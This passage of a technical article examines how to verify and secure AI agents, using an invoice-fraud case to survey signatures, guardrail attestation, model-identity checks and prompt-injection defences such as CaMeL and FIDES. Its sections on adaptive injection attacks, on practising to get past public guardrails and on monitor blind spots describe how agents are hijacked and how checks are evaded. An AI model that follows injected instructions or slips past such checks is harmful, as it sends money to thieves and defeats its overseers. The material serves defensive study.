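An agent may also have to judge a photograph, for example of goods that arrived damaged. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed statements about a file's origin and editing history. The statements include a hash of the content, so the signature is not valid for a different picture. Rajagopalan and Rao report that Google, OpenAI and Adobe adopted version 2.1 in 2024, and version 2.3 followed in 2025.

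Rajagopalan and Rao object that C2PA is used to sign what a model produces, not what it reads. But an agent can read a file that another system has already signed. The company's agent could, for example, check whether a photograph carries a valid signature from a camera or an image generator.

It is easy to hash and sign a file, but harder to get cameras, editing programs and websites to preserve the signature, because taking a screenshot or re-saving the file can remove it. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery. Even if a photo of damaged goods has a valid signature, the signature does not show that those goods were the ones the supplier delivered.

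### A genuine invoice that is still a fraud

Now suppose the thief breaks into the supplier's billing system and replaces the account ending in 4410 with the one ending in 7093. The next day, the supplier delivers an order worth €8,400. Its billing system produces an invoice, signs it and emails it to the company. The company uses every mechanism described above, and all the checks pass.

| Evidence | What it correctly establishes |
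|---|---|
| Supplier's signature on the invoice | The supplier's key signed a file that contains 7093 |
| Mail host's receipt | The harness fetched that same file |
| Web proof of the supplier's customer portal | The portal also showed 7093 |
| AEX attestation from the model provider | The request contained 7093, and the response asked for a payment to it |
| Bank's receipt | The bank received an order to pay 7093 |

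The thief still gets the money, because the false account number entered the supplier's system before anyone signed anything. Each signature is authentic, meaning that the data came from the named source and nobody changed it afterwards, but that doesn't make the account number correct.

The company could have discovered the fraud by checking its supplier file, where someone had recorded the number 4410 before the break-in, or by calling the supplier on a telephone number that the company already had. These checks help because the thief doesn't control either source, and neither check needs a signature. If the supplier file had updated automatically from the portal, it would have shown 7093 too, and checking it would not have revealed the fraud.

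Even without any theft, a dishonest supplier can sign an invoice for goods that it never sent. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, accepts signed tool records as evidence of which calls took place, but not as proof that anyone fulfilled the contract. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims rated "fully verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data.

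Authentication can still help settle who should bear the loss. The supplier's signature shows that the false number was in the invoice before it left the supplier's system, which makes it hard to blame the company's mail server or harness. If the thief had changed the file inside the company, the signature check would have failed, and the harness could have stopped the payment before the model read the invoice.

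## Proving which model processed the input

In run 5518, the agent paid the invoice without looking up the supplier. Suppose the company had tested its declared model before deployment, and the model had always looked up the supplier when a bank account was new. Then either the declared model behaved differently this time, or a different model handled the request. The context record and the signed receipts cannot show which happened, because either model could have produced the same output from the same input.

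Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways providers can save money that customers would rarely notice, such as sending requests to a smaller model when servers are busy, storing the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) in fewer bits, or dropping earlier parts of the conversation. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which 46% of the tested endpoints failed an identity check. Providers can also run a model incorrectly by accident. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens.

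The same doubt applies to safeguards. The company may have told its suppliers that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, examined every payment, but the suppliers cannot check whether it did.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to let a developer prove that a public guardrail ran, while the agent itself stays private:

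1. The developer puts the guardrail in a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The wrapper's code is public.
2. The hardware loads the wrapper and computes its hash, called the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
4. When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and hashes the message and the response together.
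5. The platform signs a report that contains the measurement and this hash, using a key that the developer cannot read.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the public wrapper, and recomputes the hash of the message and response.

Jin and colleagues built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The check detected all their simulated tampering: 10 trials with altered guardrail code, 100 with an altered report and 100 with an altered response. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and each report took another tenth of a second. The enclave machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though that meant 19 cents instead of 1 cent.

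The user must trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and to protect the signing key. Song objects that hardware attestation only moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and that it ties the method to particular chips.

In these experiments, the protected area held the wrapper but none of the models. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside services. The signed report therefore shows that the wrapper sent text to those services and acted on their replies, but not which models produced the replies. To prove which model replied, a service would have to load the weights inside protected hardware and include them in the measurement.

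Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a report as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. A private agent that can run commands inside the protected area might bypass the guardrail altogether. For the altered invoice, a valid report might only prove that a guardrail examined the payment and let it through.

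### Why a model doesn't repeat itself

A replay check runs the recorded input through the declared model again and compares the outputs. This needs no special hardware, but the same model often gives a different output the second time, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the highest-scoring token.

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A model server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the reply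 from a different token.

*MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size altered between 0.3% and 0.6% of tokens on two Llama models. At a rate of 0.4%, a 200-token reply would be identical only about 45% of the time if the changes were independent. Different serving software can have a larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports a case in which the same model diverged from the reference output at the 12th token.

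A provider can remove this variation. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted methods that give the same result whatever the batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) makes inference reproducible to the last bit, so a replay check can simply test for equality. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) does the same by computing with whole numbers, which introduces small differences from the original model. But Karvonen and colleagues note that batch-invariant methods guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. A verifier with different chips has to allow some tolerance.

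### How to set a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring how much the outputs of honest systems differ. At temperatures above zero, a model picks tokens partly at random, but the provider and verifier can share the seed that determines the random numbers. The verifier feeds the provider's reply into its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have picked at each position, given the same preceding text. An early difference therefore doesn't affect the comparison at later positions.

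Each position gets a score:

score = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_p + T × g_p)

Here, s is the model's score for a token, g is the random number that the seed assigns to it, and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the verifier's choice and p marks the provider's. If the choices match, the gap is zero. A small gap is consistent with rounding, while a large one suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from earlier runs on trusted systems.

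More than 98% of tokens matched between systems that ran the model as claimed. With 300 tokens, the test distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the trusted runs came from several kinds of chip, the threshold had to be looser, and for one model the test could no longer detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. One serving program that ran the model as claimed differed from the others about as much as a deliberately degraded setup did, so the customer has to decide what counts as the same model.

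These results are more useful for auditing a provider than for investigating a single payment, because a payment request might be 50 tokens long, which may be too few to distinguish a compressed model from the original. Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal state and detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. However, the provider has to save those fingerprints while it serves the request, and a dishonest provider could produce the text some other way and compute valid fingerprints for it afterwards.

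A verifier also needs the weights, the full context and the seed. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have all of these.

### Replay through an ordinary API

Zhou tested how well a verifier can tell which model processed an input by comparing only the text that an API returns. The study covered nine models from seven providers, repeated 100 prompts ten times each at temperature zero, and made 15,120 comparisons between outputs. The main measure was the share of character positions at which two outputs match.

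| Outputs compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with itself | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 with itself | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |
| Two different models | 0.114 |

The most repeatable model scored 5.8 times as high as the least repeatable. By this measure, Kimi's outputs were hardly more similar to each other than to another model's. The measure is strict because one added word shifts every character after it. Word overlap was less strict, averaging 0.71 between outputs from the same model and 0.32 between outputs from different models.

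Zhou's best threshold for character agreement was 0.146. At that setting, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43%, so a single check is weak evidence. Such a low threshold would also miss the change that matters most to the supplier. If a 60-character payment request differs only in the last four digits of the account number, 56 characters still agree, and the request passes with a score of 0.93.

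### What a run of passed checks proves

Many checks together can support a stronger claim. Suppose someone has replaced the declared model with another, which would fail a check on a fraction p of prompts. It passes one check with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks with probability (1 − p)^n. Now choose a small number α, such as 0.05, and rule out any p for which n straight passes would be less likely than α. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = α. Zhou calls this limit ε:

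ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

| Checks passed, with no failures | Bound at α = 0.05 | Bound at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |

After 100 passes, the company can say with 95% confidence that the model behind the API would fail the check on at most 3% of similar prompts.

The bound holds only if the checks are independent random samples of the agent's real work. Checks that are near copies of one prompt provide little more evidence than a single check. If the provider can recognise checks, it can use the right model for them and a cheaper one for everything else.

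The formula also assumes no failures, but a model whose outputs vary can fail some checks even when the provider is honest. If it passes each check 95% of the time, it would pass 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time. The verifier could loosen the threshold until honest runs almost always pass, but more substitutions would then pass too.

Even a tight bound may allow theft. If a company makes 10,000 payments a year, 0.3% is 30 payments, and an attacker would choose which 30. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three open models, and sets of checks caught about 99% of the altered versions. But the altered models' outputs also differed greatly from the originals' on harmless prompts, and Zhou leaves open whether replay would catch a subtler alteration.

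### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer verify which model produced an output without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then sends a proof with each response, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights.

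Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second from Maverick on one H100 chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof is 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving.

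FlashProve is fast, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens, which the instructions and tool descriptions of an invoice agent could fill on their own. It also proves the output of an integer version of the model, not the floating-point version that providers normally serve. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every token. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser rule.

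*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. Here too, the provider would have to serve an integer version of the model. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the original at 86% of positions. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so they suit open models and trusted auditors.

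Other systems save time by proving a random sample of the computation:

| System | What the test covered | Proving time | What can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per proof, in batches of 24 | By default, changes to all but one token of the reply |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Differences between the integer version and the original |
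| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 parts of one run | 21 minutes | Errors in the other 158 parts |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, random samples of one run | 7.5 minutes | At its default setting, errors in just under half of the computation |

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes Sampled Layerwise Proofs. The provider commits to the intermediate results of every part of the model's computation, then proves the parts at either end and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 parts is false, the chance of selecting it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%. The random choice must come from outside the provider, after the provider has committed. Otherwise, the provider could fake a part, see which parts were selected, and start again if the fake was among them. On the small model GPT-2, each new attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

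Song's FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project, works with ordinary floating-point serving, so it has to tolerate some mismatched tokens. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The account number in a 50-token payment request might take up only two or three tokens, so someone could change it under either limit.

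### What vendors offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready such techniques are for use by regulators. It bases the ratings on how many of three vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) offer each technique in some form, according to documentation from May 2026.

| Technique | Readiness | Vendors | State of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by trusted hardware | Near-term, 2 to 3 years | 1 | Google rents out protected machines, but its model API does not run on them in a way customers can verify |
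| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Needs research, 5 to 10 years | 0 | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Needs research, 5 to 10 years | 0 | None |
| Signing of tool calls and reasoning | Deployable now | 2 | The provider can recognise its own text when a customer sends it back, but outsiders cannot verify it |

So the only technique in this table that Ansari considers deployable is of little use to the supplier. A second rater scored its deployability one step lower.

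FlashProve appeared after these ratings. Ansari knew only of demonstrations on small models and considered the cost orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. FlashProve's proof for a 400-billion-parameter model weakens the first point, but its 70-fold overhead largely supports the second. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and, according to Ticong, has not announced plans to use it in its commercial Claude services.

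The taxonomy doesn't include replay checks, although some companies could use them today. A company that runs its agent on an open-weight model can save the seed and settings with each context record, and anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the run. Karvonen and colleagues spot-checked outside hosts of Llama 3.1 8B by replaying queries at temperature zero. With a closed model, the company depends on the provider to repeat the run, and the same model version must still be available when the supplier complains.

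## Keeping untrusted text from deciding what the agent does

The context record of run 5518 shows that the account number ending in 7093 came from an email attachment. An investigator learns this weeks after the payment, but the harness could have used the same information before paying. If software tracks where each value came from, it can refuse to pay any account whose number came from an email, even if nobody suspects fraud.

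*From Agent Traces to Trust (2026)*, a survey of ways to trace evidence in agents, describes the goal as keeping untrusted data from influencing sensitive tool calls. This is different from looking for malicious text, and the thief's invoice doesn't have to contain any.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and carries them through every computation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

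When software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result z gets the label

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Trusted and untrusted data together make untrusted data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Each tool call has a label for the decision to make it and a label for each argument, such as the amount or the account. Before the call runs, the harness compares these labels with the tool's policy. The policy for a payment might require a trusted decision and a trusted account number. The policy for sending a message might require that every recipient be allowed to read the contents. The check is ordinary code, so no wording in an email can override the policy.

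Language models make labelling harder because nobody can reliably tell which part of the context produced which part of the output. The safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced the output, so once an ordinary agent has read a single email, all its later decisions count as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, the share of simulated banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

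The method also depends on correct labels at the start. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as under-specified in every system it surveyed. Text that a user pastes into a request usually counts as trusted, even if a stranger wrote it. Labels also can't safely rely on the agent's own account of its sources. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent declares which untrusted sources contributed to a proposed call, and a server refuses the call if the declaration omits a source in the server's own records.

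### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

One way to keep the agent useful is to hide untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, such as "summary 1", so it can have them displayed without seeing what they contain.

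In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the privileged model's plan is correct.

Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking the source of every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it handles an email address. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work like this:

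1. The privileged model receives the company's standing instruction to pay invoices that match a purchase order. It does not receive the email.
2. It writes the whole plan as a short program: read the attachment, extract the order number and the account number, look up the order, and pay.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the attachment and labels the text "from email".
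4. The quarantined model reads the text and returns the order number and the account number.
5. The interpreter stores the account number, 7093, with the label "from email", because the number derives from the attachment.
6. The program reaches the payment. The payment rule requires a trusted account number, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks a person.

This stops both of the thief's methods. Hidden instructions might manipulate the quarantined model, but they can only change the values it returns. A false number without any instructions still carries the label. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)*, a formal language for describing agents, gives the same result in a similar example, where a recipient's address extracted from an untrusted email remains untrusted.

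CaMeL only protects actions. Narisetty and colleagues note that it does not try to stop an email summary from repeating lies in the email. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels, which are ways for private information to leak through a program's behaviour. In one, an attacker causes an error that depends on the private data.

Another limitation is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. A plan that is bound to fail can therefore use a lot of computing before it stops. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules is:

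AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any plan that could take a payment's recipient or amount from untrusted data. The checker would reject the plan above before anyone opened the attachment. It also returns the path that broke the rule, so that the model can try to write a better plan. Because the checker simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

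### FIDES and a plan that can still pay

CaMeL must write its plan before it reads anything, which makes tasks such as "read this email and do what is needed" difficult. FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. It replaces untrusted tool results with named variables and leaves trusted results visible.

If the planner needs the contents of a variable, it can read them into its context, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policy may block later actions. It can instead send a quarantined model a question about the variable that allows only a narrow answer, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to make that answer wrong but cannot fit a new instruction into one bit, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it.

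For payments, the policy must cover the tool's arguments as well as the decision to pay. The policies in Costa and colleagues' tests did not check arguments. Under such a policy, a planner could decide to pay without reading the email, insert the variable that holds 7093, and pass the check. FIDES can enforce the stricter rule. Costa and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires a message's recipient to be trusted, but not its text.

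The stricter rule causes a problem for honest invoices, which also arrive by email. The agent could take the account number from the supplier file, where it ends in 4410. But if the agent searches that file for the supplier's name on the invoice, the result is also untrusted, because the email determined which record the agent fetched.

The company can avoid this by starting from its own list of open purchase orders. For each order, the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether the invoice matches, and the model returns yes or no. If it returns yes, the agent pays the amount on the order to the account in the supplier file. The thief's invoice would then trigger a payment of €8,400 to the real supplier. At worst, a forged invoice could make the company pay a real supplier too early.

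### A simpler rule that needs no labels

Many companies run agents that cannot track the source of every value. These companies can instead follow the "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison covered in *Prompt injection* in November 2025. Under this rule, someone should supervise any agent that combines all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to act on the outside world. Willison had earlier called the similar combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

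The invoice agent has all three, since it reads email from strangers, has access to the company's bank account and sends money. The company would have to supervise it or remove one of the three, for example by letting the agent prepare payments that a separate system sends. The rule is easy to apply, but it treats a payment to 4410 the same as a payment to 7093, so the supervisor has to check both. With labels, the software can allow the first and block the second.

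### What the tests show

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Testers plant instructions in the data the agent reads and count how often it carries them out.

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. With the policy checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding untrusted text alone was not enough. The added security also lowered the share of banking tasks completed, from 98.8% for the ordinary agent to 52.5% for FIDES.

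CaMeL did better in its designers' own tests. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% without a defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL (2025)* reports delays of more than ten seconds when the quarantined model processes ten emails.

Other defences train the model to ignore injected instructions, or filter them out before the model reads them. These are easier to add to an existing agent, but they only make each attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. They also cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defence broke twelve such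 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero because they had tested only against a fixed set of attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) automates this kind of adaptive test for ten defences and five models. A language model revises each attack over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. In one attack, similar to the invoice case, PIGuard let through a bill with an altered payee because nothing in it read like an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

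The table shows their results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed with no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.8% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like injections | 100% | 0% | 9.0% |
| DataFilter | A trained model removes injected instructions | 100% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
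| Progent | Limits tool calls to rules that a model derives from the user's request | 81.3% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| CaMeL | Plans without untrusted text and tracks sources | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted text | 81.2% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on the banking tasks with all five models, but with DeepSeek it completed only 6 of the 16 tasks, down from 15. With GPT-5.4-mini, the number fell less, from 10 to 7. Since each task is worth about six percentage points, small differences in completion mean little. The filters also do more harm than they appear to on the banking tasks. Across banking, Slack and travel together, PIGuard cut DeepSeek's completion rate from 89.5% to 45.6%, partly because it removed text that the agent needed.

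ROPE appears to offer the best balance, but some of the same researchers designed it. It was also less secure outside banking. With GPT-4o-mini, 11.4% of adaptive attacks on Slack tasks succeeded.

None of the five models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and better models may lose less. In Costa and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But even with a better model, someone must still write policies for each application, which is why Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. AgentDyn's developers had found that CaMeL stopped every attack on the benchmark but completed no tasks with any model.

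Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to the documents. For GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details, 31% when some details came from a document, and 54% when the document determined the action itself, though the last figure comes from only 24 cases. "Pay this invoice" is in the middle group because the amount and payee come from the document.

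### When the supplier really changes banks

Suppose the supplier closes the account ending in 4410 and opens one ending in 2286. It emails the new number to the company and prints it on its next invoice. The notice is genuine, but the rule still blocks the number because it has the same "from email" label as the thief's. The label records only where the number came from, so it can't show whether the number is correct. The plan that starts from open orders would also fail, because it would try to pay the closed account.

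Someone at the company has to confirm the change by phone and update the supplier file while the supplier waits for its money. Letting emails update the file automatically would avoid the delay, but 7093 could then come out of the file with a trusted label.

The benchmarks show the same loss. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues say FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because it cannot distinguish a good instruction in an untrusted file from a bad one.

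Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such results exaggerate the cost of labels. A company that takes prompt injection seriously would not let an unprotected agent make payments alone, but would have a person approve each one. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-5 completed without needing any approval:

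| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| FIDES, approval only when a check fails | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the planner about labels and policies | 72.7% | 80.0% |

By this measure, labels make the agent more useful, because people have to step in less often. But the planning is expensive. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents with basic labels, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. The comparison assumes that people approve sound actions and reject bad ones, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without looking closely.

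Prudentia reduces the number of approval requests by letting a person endorse data, or mark it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten harmless tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. For the new bank details, the person should endorse only the confirmed account number, because endorsing the whole email would also mark any hidden instructions in it as trusted. The phone call is still necessary, because a person who only compares the number on the screen with the email will approve 7093 as readily as 2286.

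## Checking an action before it is carried out

When a model proposes an action, a program can check the source label, the amount, the agent's earlier steps and the bank's information about the account. In all these checks, software outside the model decides whether the action happens. The natural place for this decision is just before the harness carries out a tool call. When the model requests a payment of €8,400 to the account ending in 7093, a policy check can allow the payment, refuse it or pass it to a person before any order goes to the bank.

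Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary checks, which the agent can choose not to call, from enforced checks, which every action must pass through. Security engineers call enforced checking complete mediation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's list of design principles.

Whether a check is enforced depends largely on where the bank credentials are stored. If the agent can run code on a machine that stores them, it can write a few lines that call the bank directly and bypass the check. The credentials should therefore be kept with the checking program. If that program crashes, payments should stop until it is running again. Kaptein and colleagues consider this the only acceptable default where regulators require guarantees.

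### Limits on access, money and time

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. Companies can apply it to agents through several kinds of limits, most of which long predate agents.

| Limit | Example for the invoice agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can read the invoice mailbox but not the payroll files | The altered invoice is in the invoice mailbox |
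| Tool allowlist | It can read attachments, look up orders and suppliers, and pay | The payment tool accepts any account |
| Short-lived credentials | Its access to the bank expires after ten minutes | A fraudulent payment takes seconds |
| Spending limit | It can pay at most €10,000 at a time | The thief asked for €8,400, and could split a larger sum |
| Isolated execution | Its code runs in a sandbox, cut off from other files and most of the network | The payment leaves through a permitted connection |

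All five would let the thief's payment through, because the company set the agent up to pay invoices from that mailbox. They do limit the damage, since a hijacked agent could not read the payroll files or empty the account in one payment. A list of approved accounts, kept by the payment service, would stop the payment to 7093. Like source labels, it would also hold up payments to a supplier's genuine new account.

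Outside services often make least privilege hard to apply. Tallam's example is a permission that opens an entire mailbox when the task concerns a single thread.

### When every step is allowed

Suppose another of the company's agents must read client files and send email to answer customers' questions. Checking each call on its own would miss the leak described earlier, in which an agent reads confidential records and then emails an outsider.

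Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes the earlier steps into account:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details. P is the path so far, a list of steps that each have a type, an input and an output. The proposed next step is s\*, and Σ holds facts shared across all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out s\* would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce that probability.

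An ordinary permission is a special case that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 otherwise. It ignores the path, the shared facts and the details of the action.

One of their example policies targets leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and when the agent tries to send something outside, the policy returns the highest level it has read so far, divided by the maximum. If the scale runs from 0 to 4 and the client file is at level 3, the two checks give these scores:

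| Proposed step | Permission check | Highest level read before the step | Leak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public price list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the client's file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email an outside address | 0 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

If the agent had sent the email before opening the file, the leak policy would have returned 0.

A policy engine then combines the scores of all active policies:

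v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If a second policy returns 0.1 because the run is getting long, v = 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775. The company sets thresholds that determine whether the engine allows the step, pauses it for a person or a corrective hint, or ends the task.

With this formula, ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy rates as very suspicious. Multiplying the terms also assumes that the policies fail independently, and two rules about the same email probably don't. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that scores in current systems tend to measure severity, because nobody has enough labelled runs to turn them into real probabilities.

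A yes-or-no rule would be enough for the invoice agent. The engine could refuse any payment unless the path contains a supplier lookup that returned the same account number. Run 5518 contains no lookup, so the engine would have refused the payment. The shared facts matter when several agents make payments, because the engine can enforce a daily limit only if it has access to their combined total.

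### Tracking what went into a file

The leak policy is crude because its score depends on what the agent has read but not on what it is sending. Emailing someone a parking map in the afternoon would score 0.75 if the agent had read a client's file that morning.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more precise monitor. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then request to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the monitor records which files each new file came from, and it flags the request because report.csv came from the raw rows. If its records have a gap, the monitor returns "unknown".

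They tested the monitor with two small open models on scripted attacks:

- Without it, the models carried out the forbidden act in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. With it, the numbers fell to 6 and 7.
- The number of legitimate tasks completed, also out of 120, fell from 104 to 100 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other.
- In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of those steps, it caught 16.
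- When some events were missing from its records, it caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown case cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 77%.

The last result suggests that a company needs nearly complete records to enforce rules of this kind. Attacks adapted to the monitor also lowered its catch rate, to 60 of 80.

### Facts that someone else must confirm

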